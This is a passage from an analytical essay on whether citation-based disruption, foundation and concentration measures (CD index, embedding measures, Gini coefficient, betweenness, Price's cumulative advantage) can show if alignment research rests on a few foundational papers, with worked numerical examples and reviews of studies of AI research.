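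Yearly averages are therefore not comparable if papers from some years have had longer to collect citations. Suppose the papers from every year average -0.02 after one year, 0.01 after three and 0.05 after five. In October 2026, an analyst who uses all citations to date will find averages of about 0.05 for 2021, 0.01 for 2023 and -0.02 for 2025. She could easily report a steady decline in disruptiveness, although each year's average changes with age in the same way.

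The direction shown in this illustration is plausible for influential papers. Leibel and Bornmann cite a study of 646 Nobel-winning papers in which those published after 1980 took longer to reach positive scores than earlier ones. If important alignment papers behave similarly, they will look more consolidating over a short citation window than over a longer one.

To compare years fairly, the analyst should use the same citation window for all papers and leave out any that have not completed it. With a two-year window, the most recent eligible papers are from October 2024. She can check whether two years is enough by scoring papers from 2018 to 2021 after both two and five years. If the two rankings disagree, the two-year scores of later papers are not a reliable guide to their eventual scores.

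Calendar-year windows treat papers from January and December differently. This is a bigger problem for preprints and forum posts, because other researchers can cite them within weeks. arXiv and the forums record exact dates, so the analyst can measure the window in months instead.

### Two records for one paper

An alignment paper may appear on arXiv in 2021 and in conference proceedings in 2022. If a database keeps a separate record for each version, it splits the citations between them.

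Suppose 30 of the focal paper's 50 citing papers cite the preprint and 20 cite the conference version, and both groups have the usual three-to-two ratio of N_F to N_B. The preprint record then has N_F = 18 and N_B = 12. Eight other papers cite the conference version and one of the references, so they are counted as citing only the references and raise the preprint's N_R to 58. The preprint's score is (18 - 12) / (18 + 12 + 58) = 0.07. By the same reasoning, the conference record scores (12 - 8) / (12 + 8 + 62) = 0.05. The correct score, with all 50 citations on one record, is 0.10.

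Duplicate records for a reference have the opposite effect. If the focal paper cites the preprint of an earlier work and later papers cite its published version, the database will not show that they share a reference. Suppose eight papers in N_B and ten in N_R cite none of the focal paper's other references. The eight move to N_F, the ten drop out, and the score rises to (38 - 12) / (38 + 12 + 40) = 0.29. Duplicate records for citing papers can raise or lower the score, depending on which group the papers belong to. If ten papers in N_F appear twice, for example, the score becomes (40 - 20) / (40 + 20 + 50) = 0.18.

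Separate records also cause dating errors. Pasin and Sixt's procedure for a five-year index keeps only citations from one to five calendar years after publication. If a preprint appeared in 2021 but the database uses the journal version's 2023 date, the calculation loses every citation from 2021, 2022 and 2023, which may include most of the field's first reactions. The wrong date can also make an earlier paper seem to cite a later one, and a routine that deletes such links will delete a genuine citation.

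An analyst can correct for multiple versions of a paper by merging them into a single work, giving it the date of the first public version and counting each citing work once. Authors often add references during review, so the versions may have different reference lists. The analyst can combine the lists or use the final one, as long as she treats every paper the same way. Matching titles and authors will find most duplicates, but titles sometimes change between versions, so she should check the top-ranked papers by hand.

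Authors often announce a paper with a forum post that summarises it, and later posts may link to the summary instead of the paper. It makes sense to merge the summary with the paper, since they present the same contribution. But a post that proposed an early form of the idea a year before the paper should remain separate, because merging it would erase a step in the history the network is meant to record.

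### Discoveries made at the same time

When two groups have the same idea at about the same time, later authors often cite both papers. If one paper cites the other, the index treats the cited paper as a predecessor that later authors still rely on.

Suppose the focal paper adds a citation to a twin, a paper that presents the same idea. Of the 30 papers in N_F, 27 also cite the twin and so move to N_B. Another five papers cite only the twin and join N_R. The score falls from 0.10 to

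(3 - 47) / (3 + 47 + 55) = -0.42

The focal paper now looks strongly consolidating because its authors acknowledged their colleagues' work.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that a single citation can have this effect on famous discoveries. One example is the mechanism that gives elementary particles mass, which François Englert and Robert Brout proposed in 1964, a few weeks before Peter Higgs proposed it independently. Kim and colleagues' web page about the work, *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, gives Englert and Brout's paper a score of 0.15, in the top 2.8%, and Higgs's paper a score of -0.27, in the bottom 0.1%.

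Sometimes both papers rank at the bottom, as happened with two 1970 papers on reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One was by David Baltimore and the other by Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani. In their 2023 study of declining disruptiveness, Park, Leahey and Funk published scores for three papers. Two were negative: Baltimore's, at -0.55, and a 1965 physics paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, at -0.22. Kim and colleagues list both of these papers among those on which the CD index and their own measure disagree most. The 2023 study's two examples of consolidating papers may therefore have negative scores largely because of citations between closely related papers.

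However, Kim and colleagues use "simultaneous" loosely. They pair Kohn and Sham's paper with one that Kohn had co-written a year earlier, which makes it closer to a sequel than an independent discovery. The same problem affects any series whose parts cite each other. Kim and colleagues examined 57 milestone physics papers with disruption scores in the bottom 10% and attributed 25 of these scores to citations between simultaneous discoveries or between parts of one team's series. After they removed these papers, the remaining milestones mostly had high scores. But they examined only low-scoring papers, so removing any of them was bound to make the rest look more disruptive.

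Authors on alignment forums often write series, and may develop one argument over ten linked posts. A later post that links to two or three posts in a series tends to count as consolidating for all but the earliest of those it links to. Self-citation can add to this, and *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* notes that self-citation raises N_B, so the no-k variant is biased too.

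The simplest fix is to score twins and series as one contribution. In the example, suppose the twin and the focal paper have the same older references, and the five papers that cite only the twin cite none of those references. Together, the two papers have N_F = 35, N_B = 20 and N_R = 50, for a score of 15 / 105 = 0.14. The analyst needs a rule for what counts as a twin, such as the same central idea and publication within six months, and should apply it before seeing any scores. Otherwise she could raise a favoured paper's score by declaring its closest predecessor a twin.

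### An embedding-based measure

Kim and colleagues' own solution is the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure, which uses the whole network instead of only a paper's immediate neighbours. It represents each paper by two vectors, or lists of numbers. The past vector describes the work that the paper builds on, and the future vector describes the work that follows it. The calculation has four steps:

1. A program takes many random walks through the network, following citations to earlier or later papers.
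2. When a walk moves forward in time, the program adjusts a paper's future vector so that it better predicts the past vectors of the papers the walk reaches.
3. When a walk moves backward, the program adjusts the past vector so that it better predicts the future vectors of the earlier papers.
4. After training, the score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the paper's two vectors. It runs from 0, when they point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions.

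The future vector ends up close to the average past vector of the papers that descend from the focal paper. If those papers build on the same work as the focal paper did, the focal paper's past and future vectors will be similar and its score will be low. For example, with two-number vectors, a past vector of (1, 0) gives a score of 0.2 if the future vector is (0.8, 0.6) and a score of 1 if it is (0, 1).

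One citation between twins changes only some of the walks, so it affects the new measure much less than the CD index, where it can move nearly every citing paper from N_F to N_B. Both Higgs-mechanism papers score at about the 96th percentile on the new measure. Kim and colleagues also tested whether higher scores were associated with expert recognition. The odds ratio was 1.23 for milestone papers and 1.34 for Nobel papers, where 1 means no association. Both results were statistically significant, while those for the CD index were not.

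The vectors can also help find twins, because two papers with the same idea should have similar future vectors. Kim and colleagues found 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked 80 highly cited ones by hand and judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries, in their loose sense of the term. For an alignment corpus, the method would be useful for listing possible twins, which someone who knows the field could check.

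There is otherwise little evidence for using the measure on alignment research. The smallest network that Kim and colleagues list has 644,000 papers, while an alignment corpus may have only a few thousand documents. With 100 numbers per vector, the setting in their example code, the program would have to learn 600,000 numbers for a corpus of 3,000 documents, possibly from only 20,000 citations. A missing forum post would also interrupt the walks, just as it removes papers from N_B. Readers also cannot check the score from three counts, as they can with a CD index.

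It would be safer to train on a large network of computer-science papers and alignment posts, and to report results only for the alignment documents. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing ranks instead of raw scores, because the scale of the scores depends on training settings. The analyst should also repeat the training several times with different random walks, since a paper that ranks near the top in one run and near the middle in the next cannot support either account.

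Many of these repairs can be made in more than one defensible way. Leibel and Bornmann addressed the dispute over team size by running every defensible version of the analysis, and that approach would work here too. Two options each for including forum posts, counting outside citations, setting the minimum number of citations, choosing the window and merging series would give 32 versions. A paper that ranks among the ten most disruptive in 30 of them is a much stronger candidate for a foundational contribution than one that does so in five.

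## What disruption scores measure, and what they have shown for AI research

If a paper ranks near the top under most defensible versions of the analysis, its unusual citation pattern is probably not an artifact of the chosen settings. But the pattern supports the concentrated account only if it means that later researchers built on the paper's ideas instead of on earlier work. Researchers disagree about whether the index measures anything like this.

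### Objections to the index

In a 2026 article in *Science*, Cui and colleagues defined disruption as "the replacement of established ideas with new ones". They argued that academics' work becomes less disruptive with age, and connected this with the end of mandatory retirement. Larrègue and Gingras reply that a high disruption score shows only that later authors cite a paper and leave out the papers it cited. Authors have many reasons for doing this. They cite to persuade readers, or use a famous paper as a symbol for an idea, and sociologists have no accepted theory of why authors choose one paper over another. Inferring a change in ideas from a change in reference lists therefore takes further evidence.

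They also doubt that important work has to displace anything. They cite research finding that most breakthroughs answer an existing question and fit the current literature. In sociology, Durkheim and Marx are still among the most cited authors, so a successful new theory may never push them out of reference lists. Something similar could easily happen in alignment. Making a well-known proposal work would be a major advance, but most papers that cited the new paper would probably cite the original proposal too.

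Some of Larrègue and Gingras's other objections are easier to answer. Three later papers can be enough to produce a score of 0.33, but a minimum citation count or shrinkage deals with that. The country ranking is harder to answer. In the data they reanalysed, Iraq and Nigeria lead the world in the share of papers with a positive score. Iraq's share is more than twice China's, although the average career age of researchers is between 5.2 and 5.5 years in all three countries. They conclude that defenders of the index must accept either that Iraqi and Nigerian science is exceptionally disruptive or that people are using their prior beliefs to decide when to trust the index.

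Defenders of the index can escape this dilemma if they have good independent reasons to distrust it under certain conditions. Missing references and low citation counts can both inflate the share of positive scores, and an analyst can check for both. But defenders who make this argument have to run those checks and show that the ranking changes. Larrègue and Gingras also point to Leibel and colleagues' finding that disruption indices did not correlate with researchers' assessments of their own work, which missing references alone are unlikely to explain.

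### The inventory of 105 studies

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive case that the index tracks something real. The team started with 1,587 works that cited at least one of four influential articles on disruption, added others by hand, and kept the 105 with original evidence on trends over time. Their inventory is not neutral, because the team includes Funk, who co-invented the index, and Park and Leahey, his co-authors on the disputed 2023 study.

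Of the 85 studies listed from 2023 onwards, 76 are marked as finding a decline in disruptiveness. Wu and colleagues give particular weight to studies that don't use citations, because errors in citation data can't affect them. One analyzed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Another found that a leading firm was less than half as likely to lose its position to a rival as in the late 1990s. Others found declines in car designs, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints.

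Wu and colleagues also argue that an artefact would affect every field alike, whereas some fields, such as fetal surgery, have become more disruptive. But the known artefacts also vary between fields, which weakens this argument. Reference lists have lengthened faster in some fields than in others, and databases have improved unevenly across fields.

The number of studies also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Twenty of them used the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph. The studies marked with downward arrows include the critiques by Holst and colleagues and by Petersen and colleagues, who attributed much or all of the decline to artefacts. Other studies measured something only associated with disruption, such as the share of newcomers on research teams. Measures that don't use citations can favour the earliest items in a dataset, because those items have no recorded predecessors.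 In a study of 12,554 mobile products, the first product lines scored highest for all four companies. This may be a real feature of innovation, but a record with a fixed starting date would also tend to produce this pattern.

Even if the decline is real, the index may still rank individual papers incorrectly, and an analyst needs a correct ranking to test the concentrated account. Two measures can both fall for decades and still identify different papers in a given year as disruptive.

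The index is easier to defend if it is interpreted more modestly, as a measure of how a research community received a paper. Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) interpret it this way in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, and say that it does not capture the direction in which research is heading. One of them, James Evans, co-wrote the 2019 study that first applied the index to papers. On this interpretation, a positive score means that later authors tended to find it sufficient to cite the paper without its predecessors. A list of such papers is useful for deciding what to read, but the analyst still has to find out why people cited them that way.

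### Disruption and novelty

A paper can be original before anyone has cited it, so a measure of novelty should not depend on citations to the paper. Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic Novelty*, constructed three such measures. They represented a field as a network of topics, with a link between two topics whenever a paper cites work on both. A paper can then be novel in three ways:

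- A pioneer introduces topics that the field has not cited before. Its score is the number of new topics.
- A maverick links topics that had no direct link. Each new link scores 1 - 1/d, where d is the number of steps that used to separate the two topics, and the paper's score is the average. A link between topics three steps apart scores 0.67, and a link between unconnected topics scores 1.
- A vanguard strengthens links that have appeared only a few times, and ranks higher the rarer those links were.

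They applied the measures to 41,623 papers on philanthropy and nonprofit organisations, and compared each paper with simulated papers whose topics were chosen by popularity. The standardised scores had almost no correlation with the disruption index (-0.041 for pioneers, -0.036 for mavericks and 0.034 for vanguards). The raw scores for mavericks and pioneers had stronger correlations with it, at 0.399 and -0.244 respectively.

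Ai and colleagues also measured whether later papers took up a pioneer's new topics. The standardised score had a correlation of 0.323 with disruption, which would fit the idea that the disruption index captures reception more than originality. But the raw score's correlation was -0.055, so the result depends heavily on standardisation.

The near-zero correlations do not refute the index, since Cui and colleagues had distinguished disruption from novelty. The test also included only papers with positive disruption scores, so it cannot show whether novel papers tend to be disruptive or consolidating. Its topics were 254 broad subject categories, so a paper with a completely new theory of charitable giving would count as a pioneer only if it cited a subject new to the field. Most alignment papers would probably fall into a handful of these categories. Still, the results are a good reason not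 to treat a disruption score as a measure of originality.

### Separating foundations from tools

The most useful criticism for alignment comes from Hongbo Fang and James Evans, who argue in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* that the disruption index mixes two kinds of influence. Later authors may cite a paper without citing its references because it started a new line of research, or because they used it as a tool and had no interest in the work it built on.

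Fang and Evans classify each citation to a focal paper by what else the citing paper cites. The citation is foundational if the citing paper cites more of the other papers that cite the focal paper than of the focal paper's references, extensional if it cites more of the references, and generalising if it cites neither. The foundation index is the share of citations to the focal paper that are foundational, and the other two indices are calculated the same way.

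In the running example, the 50 citing papers might divide as follows:

| Citing papers | Group in the CD index | Other papers they cite | Type of citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | N_F | None of the references or other citing papers | Generalising |
| 8 | N_F | Some other citing papers, but no references | Foundational |
| 5 | N_B | More other citing papers than references | Foundational |
| 15 | N_B | More references than other citing papers | Extensional |

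The foundation index is 13/50 = 0.26. If all 30 papers in N_F had cited other citing papers, it would be 35/50 = 0.70, and if none had, it would be 5/50 = 0.10. The CD index is 0.10 in all three cases.

Fang and Evans illustrate the difference with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its introduction discusses an older type of network, long short-term memory, together with several papers that extended it, which makes that citation foundational. The citation for layer normalisation, a technique the paper also uses, is generalising because the paper mentions it briefly and cites no related work with it.

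Across about 23 million papers, the disruption index correlated at 0.37 with the generalisation index and only 0.05 with the foundation index. About 74% of the citations that count as disruptive were generalising. In the full text of their papers, authors mentioned a generalising reference 1.31 times on average, compared with 1.59 times for a foundational one, and they were more likely to use the generalising reference as a component. The foundation index identified prize-winning papers better than the disruption index did.

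This is strong evidence that papers with high disruption scores often introduce tools. An alignment benchmark could therefore score higher than the paper that defined the problem it tests. An analyst who finds a small group of highly disruptive alignment papers should calculate their foundation indices before treating them as support for the concentrated account.

But the foundation index alone does not distinguish tools from ideas. A paper that tests a model on a benchmark may compare its results with those of earlier papers that used the same benchmark, and its citation to the benchmark would then tend to be foundational. Fang and Evans found that "dataset" was among the words that appeared more often in the titles of papers with high foundation scores. The index also takes time to become informative, because the first paper to cite a work has no other citing papers to cite. A recent alignment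 paper may have a low foundation index just because it has few follow-ups yet.

Wu and colleagues list Fang and Evans's work as evidence that disruptiveness is declining. Its current version reports that the average score for foundational work fell from 0.025 in 1991 to 0.022 in 2024. But the generalisation index rose from 0.218 to 0.382 over the same period, and Fang and Evans conclude that innovation has moved from within fields to between them. The timing of that change is uncertain, because the turning point moved from about 1990 to about 2010 when they included papers without recorded references.

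### Has AI research become more disruptive?

Studies of AI research disagree about the trend. According to the inventory, Tang and colleagues (2024) ranked 646,100 AI papers published between 1950 and 2019 by disruption. The average percentile fell until 2014 and then rose, which they connected with the arrival of deep learning. Researchers may have stopped citing older methods, or they may have cited deep learning's widely shared architectures and software as tools. The CD index does not distinguish between these explanations.

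Two other studies in the inventory found no such recovery. One, also from 2024, used a text-based measure on about 665,000 papers by AI researchers and concluded that papers were becoming less disruptive. The other, a 2023 thesis by Van Zutphen, found that the disruptiveness of AI papers in Web of Science still appeared to be declining in the last years before 2020. The apparent rise after 2014 may therefore depend on the measure or the corpus.

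Wu and colleagues report that Cao and Cai (2026) studied AI patents from 1976 to 2020 and found a noticeable fall in disruption over the last two decades in nearly every branch of AI. This is compatible with a rise among papers, because companies may patent refinements of methods that first appeared in papers. It is also weak evidence about alignment, where most research appears in papers and forum posts.

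In *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, Lau and Lau used the no-k variant to score 16,202 papers from four leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2024. The mean score fell in 2021 and rose through 2023 and 2024, which they link to transformers and large language models. The result is exploratory because most of the papers had not yet had five years to collect citations. The sample also left out many papers, since the four conferences published about 16,300 in just two of the five years, 2020 and 2024, and 59% of the papers it did include came from CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

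Lau and Lau also found a few papers with very high disruption scores and few citations, and suggested that these would influence the field before it recognised them. Chance is a simpler explanation, because scores based on few citations can easily be extreme. In a few years, someone could use their data to test the prediction by checking whether these papers gained more citations than others that started with equally few.

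### What happens inside a single conference

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) is the study that most resembles an analysis of alignment papers. It covers 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025, including rejected ones. Like an alignment corpus, this set contains many preprints and recent papers, and Huang counted only citations between ICLR submissions.

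The CD index did badly under these conditions. It scored only 35% of the papers, and those scores clustered near 0 and 1. Only one of the eight papers that won ICLR's Best Paper award in 2024 and 2025 received a score. Much of the cluster near 1 is probably an artefact, because papers that cite only work outside ICLR are scored as if they cited nothing.

Huang also tested whether disruption measures could identify the 2% of papers most cited by other ICLR submissions. The probability that one of these papers scored higher than a paper outside the group was 0.60 for the CD index and 0.83 for the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure developed by Kim and colleagues. Any measure that rises with citations would do well on this test, so the result doesn't show that the newer measure is better at detecting disruption. The newer measure placed one Best Paper winner, on score-based generative models,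 at only the 26th percentile. Huang explains that the measure tends to rank important follow-ups low because the papers that build on them stay close to the earlier work.

The average of the newer measure stayed almost flat from 2017 to 2025, with neither a decline nor a deep-learning revival. The measure was also almost unrelated to reviewers' scores, and accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average (0.760 and 0.762). Huang suggests that reviewers select for rigour and immediate contribution more than for long-run influence. Alternatively, the measure may pick up citation patterns that have little to do with a paper's merits. The study has no human judgements of which papers changed the field, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

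Simultaneous discoveries seemed much rarer than in physics. Only four of 162 candidate pairs were on the same topic. Huang suspects that preprints turn parallel discoveries into a sequence, because the second group can read and cite the first group's paper before submitting its own. If so, fast publication worsens the CD index's problem with simultaneous discoveries, because a second paper that cites the first looks more consolidating.

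Huang's alternative to a single score also has a weakness. One of its categories, "topic initiator", covers papers whose topic has at least twice the share of submissions in the next three years as in the previous two. Because the definition depends only on topic and year, every paper on that topic from that year qualifies. The definition identifies 3,063 initiators but does not show which of them, if any, started the growth.

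### Industry and academic research

Other studies compare AI researchers in companies and universities. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their work tended to be less novel and less influential afterwards. According to the inventory, the study covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021, and found that researchers' disruption scores also fell after the move.

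Moving to a company may have caused some of the decline, since companies can direct research towards products and keep results private. But companies recruit people who have recently done outstanding work, and such people are likely to do less well afterwards wherever they work. A fair comparison would be with researchers who had equally strong records but turned down similar jobs.

Chow and Poon, also students at the University of Hong Kong, compared papers instead of careers. In *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, they examined 399,881 AI papers and preprints in OpenAlex from 2010 to 2021. For each type of institution, they estimated the probability that a paper would rank in the top tenth of its year by citations or by disruption score, both measured over five years.

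| Authors' institutions | Top tenth by citations | Top tenth by disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Universities and companies | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Companies only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

Industry papers were about twice as likely as academic papers to be among the most cited, but somewhat less likely to be among the most disruptive, by 25 papers in every thousand. Noisier scores for less cited academic papers could explain part of this second difference, unless the statistical adjustment fully accounts for the noise. Chow and Poon describe their results as associations and warn that a disruption score does not directly measure quality or novelty.

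If the pattern carried over to alignment, papers from AI companies would be overrepresented among the field's hubs and underrepresented among its most disruptive papers. An analyst's conclusion about who leads the field could then depend on which measure she used.

### Applying the AI results to alignment

Nobody appears to have published disruption scores for the alignment literature as a whole, although a small study would be easy to miss. Results for AI in general can partly fill the gap, because they indicate which technical problems to expect in a literature of conference papers and preprints. General AI papers can also serve as a comparison group. If alignment papers score higher than AI papers from the same year with similar numbers of references and citations, the difference is at least not due to habits the two fields share.

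We can't infer alignment's disruption scores from the results for AI research as a whole. Alignment is a tiny part of AI research, so its papers could follow a different pattern without noticeably changing the averages. None of these studies were designed to include the forum posts where much of alignment's conceptual work appears. They also mostly compare average scores over time or between institutions, whereas the two accounts differ on whether the field depends on a few particular papers.

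The ICLR data would be a convenient place to start because the submissions and review scores are public. An analyst could pick out the alignment papers by hand, add back their references to work outside the conference, and match each paper with several other submissions from the same year. This would show whether alignment papers at a single venue have unusual disruption scores, though it would leave out forum posts and papers published elsewhere. The analyst could then read the papers with the highest disruption scores, and the passages that cite them, to see whether later authors took an idea from each paper or only used it as a tool.

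## Measuring how far citations concentrate on a few papers

Concentration measures summarise how unequally citations are distributed among the papers in a network. They show how much of a field's attention goes to a few papers, which a disruption score cannot do because it describes one paper at a time. They are easier to compute than disruption scores, but dependence on a few foundational ideas is only one of several possible causes of a high value.

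### Three measures on ten papers

Take ten invented papers, numbered in order of publication. Papers 7 to 10 have identical reference lists.

| Paper | Cites | Citations received | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none of the others | 8 | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 each | 0.01 each |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 1, 5 | 4 | 0.59 |
| 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 1, 6 | 0 each | 0 each |

The simplest measure is the share of citations that go to the most-cited papers. Paper 1 makes up the top 10% of this ten-paper literature and has 8 of the 16 citations, or 50%. The top two papers have 75%. It is best to report several cut-offs, because one cut-off doesn't show how the remaining citations are spread. Paper 1's share would be 50% whether one other paper had the remaining eight citations or eight papers had one each.

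The Gini coefficient, which Kirchner and colleagues applied to articles per researcher, uses the whole distribution. The analyst ranks the n papers from least to most cited. If c_i is the number of citations to the paper in position i, then

G = Σ(2i - n - 1)c_i / (n × Σc_i)

The numerator is 108 and the denominator is 10 × 16 = 160, so G is 0.68. The highest possible value for ten papers is 0.9, when one paper has every citation. The coefficient doesn't show whether the inequality comes from a few hubs or from many uncited papers. Here, papers 7 to 10 have no citations because nobody has published anything since they came out. Leaving them out reduces G to 0.46, although the hubs are the same.

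Betweenness identifies papers that connect others. Leaving out paper 5, there are 27 pairs of papers in which a chain of citations links the later paper to the earlier one. In 15 of these pairs, the shortest chain passes through paper 5, because papers 6 to 10 can reach papers 2, 3 and 4 only through it. Its betweenness is therefore 15/27 = 0.56, although it has only one citation. Paper 1 scores zero because it cites nothing, so no chain passes through it to an older paper. Any founding paper whose sources are outside the corpus also scores zero. If the analyst treats links as two-way, paper 1 rises to 0.50 and paper 5 falls to 0.08, so she has to report which version she used.

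The Gini coefficient can also fall over time simply because the numbers of papers and citations grow. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, simulated literatures in which a paper in the top 1% was always 64 times as likely to receive a given citation as one in the bottom 70%. They changed only the total numbers of papers and citations, in line with real data for 1996 to 2014, and the Gini coefficient still fell as the totals grew. Most of the apparent decline in citation inequality in the real data was an artefact of these changing totals.

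Alignment research is growing quickly, so an uncorrected Gini coefficient could fall and seem to favour the diffuse account. Kim, Adolph and colleagues correct for this growth by drawing the same number of papers from each year, then the same number of citations to those papers, and averaging the coefficient over repeated draws.

### How hubs arise among equally good papers

Even a correctly measured concentration may say little about the papers' merits. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, worked out what happens if success breeds success. Under his rule, the probability that the next citation goes to paper i is

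(c_i + 1) / Σ(c_j + 1)

where the sum is over all papers. The added 1 gives uncited papers a chance, and Price justified it by treating publication itself as a first citation. In the ten-paper example, the sum is 16 + 10 = 26. Paper 1 therefore has a 9/26 or 35% chance of receiving the next citation, while paper 7 has a 4% chance. If paper 1 receives it, its chance next time is 10/27, or 37%. The rule contains no term for quality.

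Price also derived the distribution that this process approaches as a literature grows. If papers receive one citation each on average, two-thirds have none, and the share with at least k citations is 2 / ((k + 1)(k + 2)). Papers with 13 or more citations then make up just under 1% of the literature but receive about 26% of all citations. Because every paper in this model is equally good, finding the same figures in alignment research would not by itself show that a few contributions were indispensable.

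The papers that benefit are mostly early ones, because they have had longer to accumulate citations. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, compared the model with data from several fields and found a substantial advantage for the first papers on a topic, often of about the size and duration the model predicts. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) gives an example from research on scale-free networks, which have a few heavily connected hubs. The founding paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers would predict, and a related model predicted a factor of about 9.5.

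A founding paper may also deserve its citations, so comparing similar papers is more informative. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) paired physics papers on similar subjects and found that the earlier paper in a pair tended to have more citations. Even this comparison does not fully separate timing from merit, since the earlier paper may have contributed the idea and the later one repeated it.

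*The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017) describes a more general version of Price's rule, in which an author who already has k citations gains a new one with probability proportional to k^α. With α = 1, the chance is proportional to existing citations, and with α = 0, existing citations make no difference. An analyst can estimate α from dated citations, but a value near 1 would not prove that popularity causes further citations. Good papers tend to have many citations already and to attract new ones, which would produce the same association.

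A skewed distribution is therefore compatible with both accounts of alignment. Most literatures have one, so finding one in alignment research would hardly change the odds between the two accounts. An even distribution would count against the historical version of the concentrated account. A more informative test is whether a paper has far more citations than others published on the same topic within a few months of it.

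### Do highly cited papers rely on other highly cited papers?

A different test is to check which papers the leading papers cite. Bornmann and colleagues used this test to compare the Newton and Ortega hypotheses on papers published in 2003 in four broad fields. The number of papers ranged from 41,095 in the social sciences to 366,974 in the physical sciences, which included computer science. They counted five years of citations to each paper and to the works it cited, and sorted both sets into percentile classes, from the top 1% down to the bottom half.

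In all four fields, papers in the top 1% by citations cited other top-1% papers more often than less cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences. Across all papers, more than 20% of references in the life and health sciences went to the top 1%, compared with less than 20% in the physical sciences and less than 10% in the social sciences. Coverage may explain part of this gap, because the database included only 3% of the social scientists' references, compared with 43% in the life sciences.

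Cumulative advantage could produce the same result if authors simply cited works that were already famous. To check for this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, whose eventual citation counts the citing authors could not have known. The results barely changed, which is good evidence that authors were not just following citation counts.

The check doesn't rule out other signals that authors can see immediately, such as a famous name or a leading journal. Popular topics could also explain the pattern. Papers on a crowded topic tend to be highly cited and to cite other highly cited papers on that topic, even if none is especially important. Large research programmes that cite their own work could have a similar effect, and Bornmann and colleagues did not remove self-citations.

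The test also measures whether papers tend to cite important work, which doesn't show that they depend on it. Bornmann and colleagues note that a considerable share of the references in top papers went to middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without that work. The top 1% of a few thousand alignment documents would be only a few dozen, so the analyst could use the top 10% and compare papers within the same research agenda. She should also repeat the check with references less than a year old, since preprints can attract attention within weeks.

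### Large fields and their established canon

Concentration also seems to increase as fields grow. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, which their database sorted into 241 subjects. The largest subject, electrical and electronic engineering, shows the pattern clearly:

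| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | slightly above 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | slightly above 20% |

The list of most cited papers also became more stable as subjects grew. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's 50 most cited papers and compared the ranking with the next year's. The predicted correlation was 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the most cited papers kept the same number of citations from one year to the next, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17% of theirs.

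Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who can't read everything published in their field rely on well-known papers to place new work, so authors cite those papers to show where their own work belongs. A large number of new papers also makes it harder for any one of them to gain wide attention. If this is right, the many modest contributions that the diffuse account describes could produce the concentrated citation pattern.

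The passage of time could explain the findings instead, since fields generally grow as they mature. Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of time and field size in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. With the calendar year held constant, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. In electrical engineering, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a top-1% paper when the field was ten times larger. So experienced researchers do change their habits, but the change is much smaller than the eight-point rise in the table.

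The pattern may also be partly statistical. The bottom half of papers could hardly receive 43.7% of citations if it included many uncited ones, so the shares probably cover only papers cited that year. When most of those have exactly one citation, inequality is necessarily low, and it can rise simply because papers begin to receive more. Chance can also change the rankings a lot even if researchers' opinions stay the same, because the fiftieth most cited paper in a small field may gain only a few citations a year.

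These results still give a rough benchmark for alignment. The 2025 shallow review included between 700 and 800 links, which puts the field near the small end of Chu and Evans's range. In a field that size, the list of leading papers should change considerably from year to year. If alignment's list barely changed, field size would not explain it, and an analyst would have more reason to check whether the field really depends on those papers.

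### Co-authorship in AI safety

Nobody appears to have published these measures for citations within alignment research. The closest evidence comes from two studies of co-authorship, which can show that collaboration depends on a few people but not that progress depends on a few ideas.

Two social-science PhD students at Columbia University built the smaller network and posted it online for comment. Its 200 papers, published between 2015 and 2025, had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected group. Fewer than 10% had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of authors above the 75th percentile for betweenness. The students concluded that a small group of researchers with multiple affiliations, many of whom had moved between universities and companies in mid-career, held the network together.

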